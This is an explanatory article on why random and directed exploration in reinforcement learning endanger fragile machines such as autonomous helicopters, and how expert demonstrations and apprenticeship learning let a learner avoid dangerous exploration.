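# Expert demonstrations instead of random exploration in safety-critical control, with the autonomous helicopter as the main case

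## Reinforcement learning and the helicopter as a control problem

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the learner, improves at a task by acting and observing the results. After each step it receives a number, the reward, and it adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Unlike a bad move in a board game, a bad action on a physical machine can destroy the machine, and small autonomous helicopters became a well-known test of how to learn despite that risk. From about 2003, researchers at Stanford and Berkeley used reinforcement learning to make unmanned helicopters hover and later fly aerobatics. They relied on recordings of human pilots where the theory of the time called for the learner to try things out for itself.

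### Hovering as a Markov decision process

The usual mathematical description of such a task is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning in Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2005) defines an MDP as a list of six items, $(S, A, T, H, D, R)$. Each item has a plain meaning when the task is to hover over a fixed point.

$S$ is the set of states. A state describes the situation at one moment, fully enough that knowing the past would not improve a prediction of what comes next (this is what "Markov" refers to). *Autonomous helicopter flight via Reinforcement Learning* (Ng, Kim and colleagues, 2003) describes the helicopter's state with twelve numbers, three each for position, orientation, velocity and rate of rotation. $A$ is the set of actions, here the settings of four controls, which the controller chooses fifty times a second. $T$, the dynamics, gives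 the probability of each possible next state for every state and action. The next state is uncertain because gusts and other disturbances can change the result of the same stick movement. $H$ is the horizon, the number of time steps until the task ends. $D$ is the distribution of starting states, since the helicopter will never begin a hover in exactly the same way twice. $R$ is the reward function, which scores each state.

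For hovering, Ng and colleagues used a reward that is really a penalty for being in the wrong place or moving:

$$R(s) = -\left[\alpha_x(x-x^*)^2 + \alpha_y(y-y^*)^2 + \alpha_z(z-z^*)^2 + \alpha_{\dot x}\dot x^2 + \alpha_{\dot y}\dot y^2 + \alpha_{\dot z}\dot z^2 + \alpha_\omega(\omega-\omega^*)^2\right]$$

Here $x$, $y$ and $z$ give the position, $\omega$ is the direction in which the nose points, stars mark the desired values, and dots mark velocities. The weights $\alpha$ bring the terms to roughly the same size. A second penalty discouraged large control inputs, and a crash subtracted 50,000 points and ended the simulated flight. In the simulator, a "crash" meant that the prediction formula had broken down numerically, which happens when too little recorded flight data lies near the helicopter's current state.

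A policy, written $\pi$, is a rule that gives the action to take in each state, or the probability of taking each action. A controller is a policy for a machine. The hovering policy in the 2003 work was a small neural network whose connections the researchers chose by hand. For instance, it set the fore-and-aft control based on how far the helicopter was ahead of or behind its target, its forward speed, and how far its nose was up or down. Adjustable weights determined how much each input counted, and learning to hover meant finding good weights.

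The utility of a policy is the sum of rewards that it can expect to collect:

$$U_M(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H} R(s_t) \,\middle|\, \pi, M\right]$$

The $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over all the flights that could result when policy $\pi$ runs in the process $M$. At fifty decisions a second, a 35-second hover has a horizon of 1,750 steps. Some researchers prefer a task with no fixed end and multiply the reward at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, with the discount $\gamma$ a little below one, so that later rewards count for less. The choice matters little in theory, because if no reward exceeds $R_{\max}$, everything after step $H$ adds at most $\gamma^H R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, which a long enough finite horizon makes arbitrarily small.

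The subscript $M$ matters because the same policy can have very different utilities on the real helicopter and in a simulator of it.

Abbeel and Ng regard the dynamics $T$ as usually the hardest of the six items to specify. The states and actions are physical facts about the machine, the task sets the reward and the horizon, and the starting states are easy to estimate, but the dynamics must often be learned from data.

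### Models, trials and exploration

One way to use such data is to first learn a dynamics model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action. Such a model can also be taken from physics. The learner then searches for a good policy inside the model and runs only the final policy on the machine. The alternative is to skip the model and adjust the policy directly from the rewards it earns in real trials.

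These approaches differ in where failures happen, which matters when the machine is fragile. Ng and colleagues scored each candidate policy on 30 simulated flights of 35 seconds, or seventeen and a half minutes of flying, and their search tested one candidate after another. They built the simulator from 339 seconds of real flight and held back another 140 seconds to check its predictions. Without a model, a learner would have had to fly its candidates on the real helicopter, including the early ones that could not hover.

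The drawback is that a policy can exploit the model's mistakes. An earlier controller for the same helicopter, designed with μ-synthesis, a technique from control theory, flew well enough in simulation but failed on the aircraft. Ng and colleagues take this failure as a sign of how delicate the problem is, not as proof against the technique.

A learned model's accuracy at a given state also depends on the data near that state, which is why a learner may need to explore. Suppose a learner has data only from gentle, nearly level flight. Its exploitation policy is the one that looks best for the task given the data so far, and for hovering that probably means staying nearly level. An exploration policy is one the learner runs to gather information. It might bank steeply to find out how the helicopter responds, even though hovering doesn't require a steep bank.

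In the general theory, a learner needs both exploration and exploitation. Without exploration, it can settle on a mediocre policy because it never tries the action that would reveal a better one. If it only explores, it never uses what it has learned to do the task. The simplest compromise is random exploration, as in the epsilon-greedy rule, where the learner usually takes the action that looks best but picks one at random with some small probability ε. Directed exploration, as in the E3 and R-max algorithms, deliberately steers the learner towards states it still knows poorly.

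### Four controls

A conventional helicopter has one large rotor on top and a small one on the tail. The pilot, or the controller, has four inputs:

- Two cyclic inputs, one fore-and-aft and one left-right. They vary the angle of each main rotor blade as it goes round, so that the disc swept out by the blades tilts, and the helicopter pitches or rolls with it.
- Collective pitch, which changes the angle of all the main rotor blades together and so raises or lowers the total thrust.
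- Tail rotor pitch, which changes the sideways push at the tail and so turns the nose left or right. A human pilot works it with pedals.

Helicopters also have a throttle. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) counts it as an additional control in its *Helicopter Flying Handbook* (2019), the manual for trainee pilots, because the rotor must keep a constant speed while the load on it changes. On many helicopters an automatic governor maintains that speed, so the learning problem usually has four inputs instead of five.

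To move a helicopter left, the controller must roll it left so that part of the main rotor's thrust points that way, because no input pushes it sideways directly. The cyclic changes the roll rate, which builds up into a roll angle. The angle produces a sideways acceleration, which then changes the helicopter's speed and position. A wrong input has therefore been acting for some time before it causes a noticeable position error.

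The twelve state numbers describe the helicopter as a rigid body, a solid object that moves and turns but does not bend. On the 2003 aircraft, a 3.6-metre Yamaha R-50, an onboard computer combined satellite positioning, accelerometers, gyroscopes and a compass to estimate all twelve fifty times a second, with a position resolution of 2 centimetres. Fewer numbers are enough to model the dynamics, because a helicopter responds to its controls in much the same way wherever it is and whichever compass direction it faces. Ng and colleagues therefore fitted their model in coordinates attached to the aircraft, which removes position and heading and leaves eight numbers. The smaller model helps when there are only a few minutes of flight data to fit it to.

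### Why a helicopter is hard to fly

The first difficulty is that a helicopter is unstable. When a gust pushes an aeroplane's nose down, the nose tends to come back up by itself. A helicopter's nose tends to keep dropping, as the FAA warns in the handbook's chapter on *Basic Flight Maneuvers*, so the pilot has to control it constantly and doing nothing is unsafe. Overcorrecting is also unsafe. The helicopter responds to the cyclic after a slight delay and keeps tilting briefly after the stick returns to neutral, so the pilot has to remove each correction before it appears to have finished working. Students commonly miss this and overcontrol.

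The controls are also coupled, so moving one requires moving the others. The FAA gives the example of a helicopter that drifts to one side in a hover. The pilot moves the cyclic the other way. This directs part of the thrust sideways and the helicopter sinks, so the pilot raises the collective. That increases the drag on the blades and slows them, so the pilot adds throttle. The extra throttle increases the torque on the body, and the pilot must press a pedal to stop the nose from swinging. At a tilt of 20 degrees, only about 94 per cent of the thrust (the cosine of 20 degrees) holds the helicopter up.

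A helicopter has to tilt to hover in place. The engine turns the main rotor one way, and the tail rotor keeps the body from spinning the other way. But the tail rotor also pushes the helicopter sideways, so the main rotor must tilt to counter that push. Ng and colleagues explain that a helicopter whose main rotor turns clockwise seen from above must tilt slightly to the right to hover. A learner that started with the reasonable assumption that a level helicopter stays in place would therefore be wrong.

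Engineers can calculate the dynamics of most aeroplanes in advance tolerably well. For helicopters, *Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning* (Abbeel, Coates and Ng, 2010) reports that no textbook model accurately predicts the dynamics from the dimensions and specifications alone, so at least part of the model has to come from flight data. Much of the difficulty comes from the airflow around the rotor. A hovering rotor pushes air down and then works in that descending air, which weakens its lift. As the helicopter picks up speed, it leaves the disturbed air behind and the same collective setting produces more lift, an effect called translational lift. The state of the airflow therefore changes how the helicopter responds, but the twelve numbers don't include it. Strictly speaking, they don't meet the Markov definition, because two helicopters with the same twelve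 numbers can behave differently next.

Small differences between aircraft also matter. The FAA tells students that no two helicopters perform the same way, and that wind, temperature, humidity, weight and equipment make even one model hard to predict. In *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight* (2006), Abbeel, Coates and colleagues at Stanford had to add a term to their dynamics model because the sensors they had attached moved the centre of gravity behind the centre of the main rotor's thrust. As a result, changing the collective also pitched the helicopter, an effect that the original aircraft's specifications would not have shown.

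### Demonstrations and baseline policies

People, however, can fly these helicopters very well. A demonstration is a recording of the states and control inputs while an expert performs the task. *Apprenticeship Learning For Helicopter Control* (Coates, Abbeel and Ng, 2009) represents it as a sequence of states paired with the pilot's inputs. The Stanford group later used 100 records a second, which gives 6,000 pairs per minute of flight.

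Apprenticeship learning uses demonstrations to help learn a controller. Each pair of successive states in a recording shows how the helicopter responded to a known input, so it can be used to fit a dynamics model regardless of what the pilot was trying to do. The whole path shows the pilot's goal and can stand in for a reward function that nobody knows how to write down. A program can also copy the pilot by fitting a rule that gives the recorded action in each recorded state. Copying requires neither a reward nor a model, but Abbeel and Ng point out that it generally lacks strong performance guarantees.

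A recording has no information about states the pilot never entered, but pilots can deliberately widen the range it covers. To gather data for a hovering model, the pilot in the work of Coates and colleagues first put the helicopter into a stable hover, then swept the sticks back and forth at varying frequencies so that the log would contain the response to many different inputs. This is a form of exploration in which an expert decides how far to go.

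A baseline policy is an existing policy, safe but not the best, from which learning starts. It might be a cautious autopilot that an engineer tuned by hand, or the pilot. A demonstration is a record of what some policy once did, while the policy itself can act again, including in states that no recording contains. Abbeel and Ng connect the two by treating the teacher as a policy $\pi_T$. They estimate its utility by averaging the rewards over its recorded trials, and use this estimate as the standard for the learner. They do not require the teacher to be good, although a poor one sets a low standard.

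The helicopter in the 2003 experiments cost about $70,000. An accurate model of it requires flight data, and the model will be least reliable in states missing from that data. Exploration policies would collect the missing data, but Abbeel and colleagues remark in the 2006 paper that such policies do not even try to fly the helicopter well. The problem is how a learner can get the data it needs when collecting it may destroy the helicopter.

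## Why exploring at random wrecks a fragile machine

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) treats safe exploration as a research problem of its own. An exploring learner takes actions whose effects it does not understand well, and some of them may lead to a state it cannot recover from, such as a crash.

Random and directed exploration both lead to crashes, but for different reasons. Random exploration adds errors to the controls, and these errors grow because the machine is unstable. Directed exploration steers the machine towards states the learner has not yet seen, some of which are crashes. Amodei and colleagues point out that neither epsilon-greedy (random) nor R-max (directed) has any mechanism for avoiding danger.

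### Random actions on an unstable machine

An epsilon-greedy learner that makes fifty decisions a second with ε = 0.1 takes about five random actions every second. Each lasts a fiftieth of a second, so on a stable machine most would do little harm. On a helicopter, a random action both disturbs the machine and replaces the correction the policy would have made.

A simplified example shows why the missing correction matters. Let a single number $x$ stand for the helicopter's tilt away from a good hover, and $u$ for the control input:

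$$x_{t+1} = a\,x_t + b\,u_t, \qquad a > 1$$

Because $a$ is greater than one, the tilt grows when nobody corrects it. A good policy chooses $u_t = -k x_t$, which multiplies the tilt at each step by $c = a - bk$, a number smaller than one. Now suppose that with probability ε the learner replaces this correction with a random input of mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. The average squared tilt then follows

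$$\mathbb{E}[x_{t+1}^2] = \left[(1-\varepsilon)\,c^2 + \varepsilon\,a^2\right]\mathbb{E}[x_t^2] + \varepsilon\,b^2\sigma^2$$

If the tilt grows by 2 per cent a step without correction and shrinks by 2 per cent with it, the bracket is about 0.97 at ε = 0.1, so the helicopter's wobble stays bounded. Once ε passes roughly one half, the bracket exceeds one and the average squared tilt grows without limit, even if the random inputs are tiny. A real helicopter tolerates less randomness than this model suggests, because its four controls are coupled and its response is delayed. Early in learning, it also has no good policy to make corrections between random actions.

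A second illustration concerns duration. Suppose that each step carries a 0.1 per cent chance of a fatal action, for instance because one action in ten is random and one random action in a hundred is fatal. A hovering episode of 6,000 steps lasts two minutes at fifty decisions a second. The chance of surviving it is

$$0.999^{6000} \approx 0.0025$$

or about one attempt in 400. On average the crash comes after 1,000 steps, which is twenty seconds. To survive the episode with 99 per cent probability, the learner would need a risk per step of about one in 600,000. It could get there by lowering ε, but then it would take only about one random action in the whole two minutes and learn very little from it.

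The calculation treats every step as equally dangerous and independent of the others, which isn't true of real flights. An input that is harmless at fifty metres may be fatal at one metre, and several inputs that are harmless on their own can be dangerous in a row. But a small risk at each step still becomes a large risk over a long episode, and control tasks have very long episodes.

### Exploring learners in a simulated hover

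Researchers can study this in a simulator without losing aircraft. In *Practical Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Barreto, Precup and Pineau (2014) ran two learners on a simulated hovering task, using a model that Abbeel and others had fitted to real flights of an XCell Tempest, a small helicopter. Every episode began at the target position, and the reward fell with distance from it. The episode ended when any state variable passed a set limit, which the researchers count as a crash. Each of the four controls had four settings, so the learner had 256 possible actions.

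One learner was SARSA, a standard method that doesn't use a dynamics model. It estimates the future reward for each action in each state, and corrects the estimate after every step using the reward it received and the action it took next. The other, iKBSF, condensed its experience into a small model with 500 representative states and used that model to plan. Both explored with the epsilon-greedy rule, which picks a random action with probability ε. The researchers set ε to 1 at first, so every action was random, and cut it by 30 per cent after every 50,000 steps.

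The average episode became abruptly longer each time ε fell. For iKBSF, a better model could also explain the jumps, because it updated its model every 50,000 steps. But SARSA updates its estimates continuously and showed the same jumps, so the simplest explanation is that random actions had been cutting the flights short.

Performance levelled off after about 70,000 episodes, probably because almost no exploration remained, as Barreto and colleagues suggest. From then on, iKBSF flew about 2.25 times as many steps as SARSA before crashing. In real flights, a safety pilot, who can take over at any moment during a test, would save many of the helicopters that left the simulation's hover limits. But even if the pilot saved 99 out of 100, 70,000 such episodes would destroy 700 helicopters.

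Better results were possible on this task. To compare algorithms, the researchers deliberately gave the learners no prior knowledge, and they note that work on harder versions usually relies on such knowledge. The experiment therefore shows roughly what it takes to learn to hover from nothing by exploring at random.

### How E3 explores

Random exploration is also inefficient. To hold an unusual stick position for one second, an epsilon-greedy learner has to draw a random action fifty times in a row, unless its current policy happens to choose that position. At ε = 0.1 the probability is $10^{-50}$, and it is even lower if all fifty actions must be the same. Directed exploration avoids this by planning a route to unknown states.

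*Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Kearns and Singh, 2002) presents the algorithm E3, short for Explicit Explore or Exploit. Kearns and Singh proved that E3 comes close to the best possible return after a number of actions that is polynomial in the number of states and the planning horizon, meaning that the number of actions grows no faster than some fixed power of them.

1. In a state that it does not know well, the learner takes whichever action it has tried least often there. Kearns and Singh call this balanced wandering.
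2. When it has tried every action in a state often enough to estimate the results accurately, it marks the state as known.
3. On reaching a known state, it builds a partial model out of the known states only. Any transition that leaves them leads to a single extra state, $s_0$, which stands for everything unknown and has no exit.
4. It plans twice in this partial model. To find an exploitation policy, it gives the known states their estimated rewards and $s_0$ a reward of zero. To find an exploration policy, it gives $s_0$ the maximum reward $R_{\max}$ and every known state a reward of zero.
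5. If the exploitation policy comes close enough to the best return possible anywhere, the learner runs it. Otherwise it runs the exploration policy for $T$ steps, and goes back to balanced wandering as soon as it enters a state it does not know.

The proof depends on a lemma that one of the two policies is always worth running. Each possible path of the best policy for the real environment either stays among the known states or leaves them. If the paths that stay fall short of the best return by more than a tolerance $\eta$, the paths that leave must contribute at least $\eta$. No path can return more than a maximum $G_{\max}$, so the probability of leaving is at least $\eta/G_{\max}$. The learner can therefore find a policy that reaches an unknown state with at least that probability. Each such visit adds data, and since the number of states is finite, eventually no unknown states remain.

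The fourth step is a problem for a helicopter. The exploration plan sets the reward of every known state to zero, so a penalty for crashing doesn't affect it. A crash that the learner has not yet experienced is part of $s_0$, which represents everything unknown and earns the maximum reward. Balanced wandering is also a problem, because it requires the learner to try every action in every state it visits, including full stick deflection close to the ground.

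The number of repetitions is large. A state becomes known only after the learner has tried each action there about

$$m = O\!\left(\left(\frac{N\,T\,G_{\max}}{\eta}\right)^{4}\mathrm{Var}_{\max}\,\log\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

times, where $N$ is the number of states, $\mathrm{Var}_{\max}$ the largest variance of the rewards and $\delta$ the permitted probability of failure. Halving the tolerance multiplies the count by sixteen. Kearns and Singh themselves say that such bounds are far too large for immediate practical use, and they expect real implementations to do much better.

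The learner also doesn't usually know the best possible return, which the fifth step uses for comparison. Without it, E3 keeps exploring as long as the exploration policy has a good enough chance of reaching an unknown state. Kearns and Singh acknowledge that this version explores every state it can reach in reasonable time before it does any exploitation. They suggest that a practical version could favour exploitation and explore less and less often, but when it did explore, it would still run a planned sequence of steps towards unknown states.

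### How R-max explores

R-max reaches the same states without separate exploration and exploitation policies. Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002) designed it for games against an opponent who might block a learner's attempts to explore. An ordinary MDP is the special case in which the opponent has only one move.

The learner begins with a deliberately overoptimistic model, in which every action in every state earns the maximum reward and leads to a fictitious state where the maximum rewards continue. It computes the best policy for this model, runs it for $T$ steps and records where each action leads. Once it has recorded an action in a state often enough, it replaces the optimistic entry with the observed frequencies and computes a new policy. The learner needs no separate rule for exploring, because it always does what looks best and untried actions look best in the model.

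This is optimism in the face of uncertainty, which Brafman and Tennenholtz describe as an older rule of thumb that had lacked a formal justification. The rule works well in a maze, because exploring a new corridor only takes time. For a helicopter, the model initially assigns the highest possible reward to a full-power dive at two metres, and the learner changes that entry only after trying the dive.

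In the proof, an action counts as known once it has been tried at least $(4NTR_{\max}/\eta)^3$ times. For a toy problem with 100 states, a horizon of 100 steps, rewards of at most 1 and a tolerance of 0.1, that is $6.4 \times 10^{16}$ trials of each action in each state. An engineer would use a much smaller threshold, but no threshold would protect the machine, because the first fatal trial destroys it.

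### Why the guarantees require dangerous visits

Brafman and Tennenholtz explain why a learner without prior knowledge cannot explore more carefully and keep the same guarantee. Suppose that in some state one action is good and the others lead to a state of very low value. The learner cannot tell which action is good until it has tried the others and compared the results.

Two imaginary helicopters behave identically except for one untried manoeuvre, which breaks the rotor on the first and produces a perfect hover on the second. A learner that never tries the manoeuvre performs badly on the second helicopter. A learner that must do well on both has to try it, and so destroys the first. It could avoid the manoeuvre only if it had some reason to believe it was flying the first.

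The usual way around this is to assume ergodicity, which means that every state can be reached from every other, so the learner can undo any mistake. Kearns and Singh begin with a related but weaker assumption and later remove it by lowering the standard the learner must meet. For discounted rewards, they require only that the learner ends up with a policy that is nearly optimal from its current state. For average rewards, both pairs of researchers measure a policy by its value from the worst starting state. These standards are mathematically reasonable, but a learner that has wrecked its helicopter still meets them, because no policy can do anything from the wreck and so every policy is optimal there.

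In 2005, Abbeel and Ng argued that running E3 on their helicopter would mean aggressively exploring parts of the state space that lead to crashes, and that running it on a chemical plant might well cause an explosion. They did not test this on an aircraft, but a test would probably add little, given how E3 chooses its exploration policies.

Amodei and colleagues suggest that exploration which follows a coherent policy over a long period could do more harm than random actions, though they don't test this with an experiment. The fifty-draws calculation partly supports the idea. Random inputs often cancel each other out, whereas a coherent plan can keep pushing the machine in one direction until it reaches a limit. If the machine is unstable, random inputs can also push it that far.

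### The first Stanford crash

The first crash in the Stanford helicopter project happened while a human pilot was exploring the flight envelope, the range of conditions in which the aircraft can fly. Abbeel and Ng report in a footnote that the pilot was moving the sticks through their extreme ranges. This put too much strain on the rotor head, the assembly that joins the blades to the shaft, and it disintegrated in mid-air.

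The pilot was an expert who was trying not to damage the helicopter, and E3 and R-max can't be assumed to fly as skillfully or as cautiously. The accident still happened because the pilot could not see from the ground how much strain the rotor head was under. None of the twelve state numbers measures that strain, so a learner would have had no warning either, even with a large penalty for hitting the ground or a rule to climb when too low.

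In another footnote, Abbeel and Ng add that none of the many dozens of exploitation policies they had flown had ever deliberately jerked the helicopter back and forth like this. Such jerking does not help a helicopter hover well. This is part of their case for learning from a demonstration and then running only exploitation policies. The evidence is limited to one accident and one group's experience, and an exploitation policy can also crash a helicopter. The comparison is still informative because the manoeuvre that broke the aircraft was useful only for gathering data.

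### A theorem about learners that try everything

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that asymptotic optimality, a natural aim much weaker than the guarantees of E3 and R-max, is enough to get a learner destroyed or incapacitated.

They assume neither ergodicity nor an MDP. The environment can be anything whose probabilities a computer could calculate, and its response may depend on the whole history of the interaction. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. A learner with policy $\pi$ is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every such environment $\nu$,

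$$V^*_\nu(h_{<t}) - V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t}) \to 0 \quad \text{with probability 1}$$

Here $h_{<t}$ is the history before time $t$, $V^\pi_\nu$ is the learner's expected discounted future reward, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $V^*_\nu$ is the highest value any policy could achieve from the same position. The learner may make any number of mistakes along the way, as long as it eventually does as well as possible from wherever it has ended up.

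The theorem also depends on the No Heaven Assumption, which is that no course of action in the real environment leads to nearly maximal reward forever. This is plausible for a hovering helicopter because gusts keep pushing it off target.

Under these conditions, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible, with probability 1. An event remains accessible if some recognisable situation keeps recurring in which a fixed plan of $k$ steps would cause the event with probability at least $p > 0$. The theorem therefore implies that the learner will either be destroyed or lose the ability to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation.

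The proof resembles the argument about the two helicopters. If a learner tries a dangerous plan several times and then stops for good, its experience cannot rule out a second environment that has been identical so far but in which one more attempt would bring maximal reward for ever. If that environment were the real one, the learner would keep missing the reward, and the gap between its value and the best value would never close. An asymptotically optimal learner therefore has to keep repeating every plan, including the dangerous one. Each attempt carries a risk of at least $p$, so, as in the hovering calculation, the chance of surviving $n$ attempts is at most $(1-p)^n$. Here the episode never ends, so that chance falls to zero.

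Cohen and colleagues prove nearly the same result for learners that meet the standard only on average over time. The theorem generally does not cover the epsilon-greedy rule, because the rule is not asymptotically optimal in environments this varied. If ε shrinks over time, the learner can miss effects that appear only at rarer and rarer moments. If ε stays constant, being outside the theorem does not make the learner safer, because the learner keeps trying every short sequence of actions by chance.

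The theorem covers only learners that cannot rule out any computable environment in advance, and an engineer who knows some physics can rule out a great many. It also concerns the limit of infinite time and gives no estimate of how soon the disaster comes. Incapacitation need not be bad, either. The researchers concede that nobody would call a chess program incapacitated because it cannot destroy itself, though they think the word fits an autopilot or a person. By the same reasoning, a drone in a padded room can no longer destroy itself but can still fly.

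A learner can also accept that it may never find the best action. AIXI, a theoretical learner that maximises expected reward over all computable environments, weighted by how probable it considers them, may stop exploring when the expected gain no longer outweighs the expected loss. Cohen and colleagues give an example with two actions. One always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives nothing until some unknown time and 1 from then on, but there is an even chance that this time never comes. With a discount of 0.9, testing the uncertain action at the start and keeping to it if it gives a reward is worth 0.5875, against 0.5 for ignoring it. After the uncertain action has failed at step 100, the probability that it will never give a reward is at least 102/103, and another test is worth less than 0.46. The learner then does best to stop testing, even though it may be giving up a large reward.

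They also describe Mentee, a learner that leaves exploration to a mentor and aims only to match or exceed the mentor's performance in the long run. Mentee can pursue this aim and survive if the mentor can be trusted to avoid the disaster in question.

### A drone that crashed on purpose

The strongest counterexample to this caution is an experiment that deliberately collected crashes. In *Learning to Fly by Crashing*, Gandhi, Pinto and Gupta (2017) wanted a small drone to fly through cluttered buildings using only its camera. They argued that human demonstrations contain no examples of what to avoid, because people steer around obstacles when they can. Human flying time also limits the amount of data.

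The researchers used a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0, a hobby drone with a protective hull around its rotors. The drone took off, picked a random direction and flew straight until it hit something. It then returned to its starting point, using a small extra camera to find its position, and repeated the process until it could not recover from a collision. After the first round, the researchers trained a policy on the data and used it to collect more difficult collisions, which happened only where the policy failed. They recorded 11,500 collisions in 20 indoor environments, over 40 hours of flying. Because the hulls were cheap and easy to replace, they considered the cost of a catastrophic failure "negligible".

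The researchers also used the crashes to label the images. An accelerometer recorded the moment of impact. They labelled images from the start of each flight as safe to fly forward and those just before the impact as unsafe, and discarded the middle. They then took a neural network already trained to recognise objects in photographs and trained it to tell the two apart. In flight, the network evaluated the whole camera image and its left and right parts. If the way ahead looked safe, the drone flew forward while turning towards the side that looked safer. If not, it stopped and turned until it found a clear direction.

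The researchers tested the drone five times in each of six environments, two of which were also in the training data. They compared it with a straight flight in the best direction, a method that estimates distances from the camera image, and people who steered by joystick, seeing only the drone's camera image. The table gives the average distance flown before a collision, in metres.

| Environment | Best straight line | Distance estimation | Trained on crashes | Human |
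|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor with glass door | 3.3 | 3.1 | 27.9 | 84.0 |
| Office floor (in training data) | 6.2 | 14.0 | 54.0 | 99.9 |
| Building entrance (in training data) | 2.7 | 13.4 | 42.3 | 119.6 |
| Hallway | 6.2 | 24.9 | 115.2 | 95.7 |
| Hallway with chairs | 2.7 | 25.5 | 86.9 | 69.3 |
| Hall with right-angle turns | 4.2 | 11.6 | 22.4 | 70.6 |

The drone trained on crashes flew farther than the distance-estimation method in every environment, and farther than the human pilots in both hallways. Its advantage was largest at the glass door, where distance estimates tend to fail because glass looks like open space. Gandhi and colleagues suggest that the network learned from collisions with glass. Five runs per environment is a small sample, but most of the differences from the distance-estimation method are large.

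Later work has continued to learn from collisions. *Collision Replay* (2021) describes a method that predicts how many steps remain before an impact. On the simpler task of telling near from far, it scored slightly better than a version of the 2017 approach. The scores were 0.86 and 0.85 when "near" meant within two steps of impact, and 0.66 and 0.62 when it meant within eight, with 1 being perfect.

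### When exploration is tolerable

The drone hit something about every twelve and a half seconds of flight, more often than the imaginary helicopter with a 0.1 per cent risk per step, which crashes every twenty seconds on average. The drone's failures were still tolerable because each broke at most a cheap part, whereas a single crash could destroy a whole helicopter.

The drone also usually flew back to its starting point by itself after a collision, so the collision was rarely irreversible. Some theoretical work before E3 had assumed that the learner could be reset to its starting states at any time. A simulator allows such resets, which is why Barreto and colleagues could run 70,000 episodes of hovering using only computing time.

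The risk also depends on which actions are random. Gandhi and colleagues randomised only the direction of flight. The drone followed commands for speed and turning, and its learner never had to discover how to stay in the air. A wrong direction led to a bump some seconds later. When a helicopter learner sets the rotor controls directly, a wrong action unbalances the machine, and the disturbance grows while the learner is still finding out what the action did.

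Having time to recover can reduce some of this risk. Amodei and colleagues suggest that a quadcopter, a drone with four rotors, might explore safely far from the ground, because a person or another policy would have time to rescue it. A designer can also program a robot helicopter to climb whenever it gets too low. Both measures deal with failures that someone has foreseen and that leave the machine working. They would not have saved the Stanford helicopter, because the pilot could not have recovered it from any height once the rotor head had broken up.

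Finally, the surroundings determine who suffers from a failure. The owner of a drone in an empty corridor can decide that the data is worth a broken hull. An explosion at a chemical plant harms people who never agreed to the experiment, so exploring there would be unacceptable even if the controller were cheap and replaceable.

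## Learning from a demonstration without exploration policies

A learner can avoid most of the visits to dangerous states that E3 and R-max make if it has a more modest goal. In their 2005 paper, which argued against running E3 on a helicopter, Abbeel and Ng sought only a controller about as good as a teacher. They proved that, for this goal, recordings of the teacher can replace exploration policies altogether. After the demonstration, every policy the learner runs on the machine is its best attempt at the task.

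### The loop

The learner knows the whole MDP except the dynamics. The designer chooses a margin $\alpha$, which is how far the final policy's performance may fall below the teacher's. The designer also chooses the number of trials for the teacher, $N_T$, and for each test, $k_1$.

1. The teacher performs the task $N_T$ times. The learner records the states and actions, and averages the rewards to estimate the teacher's utility.
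2. The learner fits a dynamics model to all the data recorded so far.
3. It searches for the best policy in that model. The search may be imperfect, as long as the result comes within $\alpha/8$ of the best.
4. It runs this policy $k_1$ times on the real machine, recording the flights and averaging their rewards.
5. If the average is no more than $\alpha/2$ below the teacher's, the learner stops and returns the policy. Otherwise it adds the test recordings to the data and goes back to the second step.

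When the number of states is finite, fitting the model means counting how often each action led to each state. If an action led to a certain state in 30 of 100 recorded attempts, that outcome has a probability of 0.3 in the model.

Control engineers already did something similar by hand. They built a simulator from recorded data and designed a controller that worked in it. If the controller failed on the machine, they adjusted the simulator until it predicted the failure. Abbeel and Ng saw their work partly as an analysis of when this practice can be expected to succeed. They also argued that a client who pays for each experiment will more readily accept a series of attempts at the task than a series of expensive flights that only gather data.

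On the helicopter, the stopping rule was less formal. In 2006, Abbeel and colleagues simply stopped once a controller worked.

### How far a model's predictions can be off

The proof uses the Simulation Lemma to convert errors in the dynamics model into errors in predicted utility. Earlier versions of the lemma appear in the work on E3 and R-max.

It measures the error at a single step by the variational distance between the true distribution of next states, $P$, and the model's, $\hat P$:

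$$d_{\mathrm{var}}(P,\hat P) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{s'} |P(s') - \hat P(s')|$$

If a helicopter stays level with probability 0.90 and tilts with probability 0.10, but the model assigns these outcomes probabilities of 0.85 and 0.15, the distance between the two distributions is 0.05. This is the amount of probability that the model wrongly shifts from one outcome to the other.

Now take a policy $\pi$ and a set of state-action pairs (a state together with an action taken there). Suppose that the model is within $\varepsilon$ of the truth for every pair in the set, and that on the real machine $\pi$ stays inside the set for a whole trial with probability at least $1-\eta$. Then the utility of $\pi$ on the real machine $M$ and its utility in the model $\hat M$ satisfy

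$$|U_M(\pi) - U_{\hat M}(\pi)| \le H^2\varepsilon R_{\max} + \eta H R_{\max}$$

The first term comes from accumulated prediction errors. Each step adds at most $\varepsilon$ to the error in the predicted distribution of states, so after $t$ steps that error is at most $t\varepsilon$, and the error in the expected reward at that step is at most $t\varepsilon R_{\max}$. The sum over all steps is at most $H^2\varepsilon R_{\max}$. The second term covers trials that leave the set, where the prediction might be wrong about the entire reward.

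For a task of ten steps with rewards between 0 and 1, let $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $\eta = 0.02$. The bound is $100 \times 0.001 + 0.02 \times 10 = 0.3$, so a policy with a predicted utility of 8 has a true utility between 7.7 and 8.3. The lemma holds even if the model is inaccurate outside the set. For example, a model for hovering can be completely wrong about inverted flight, as long as the hovering policy almost never turns the helicopter over.

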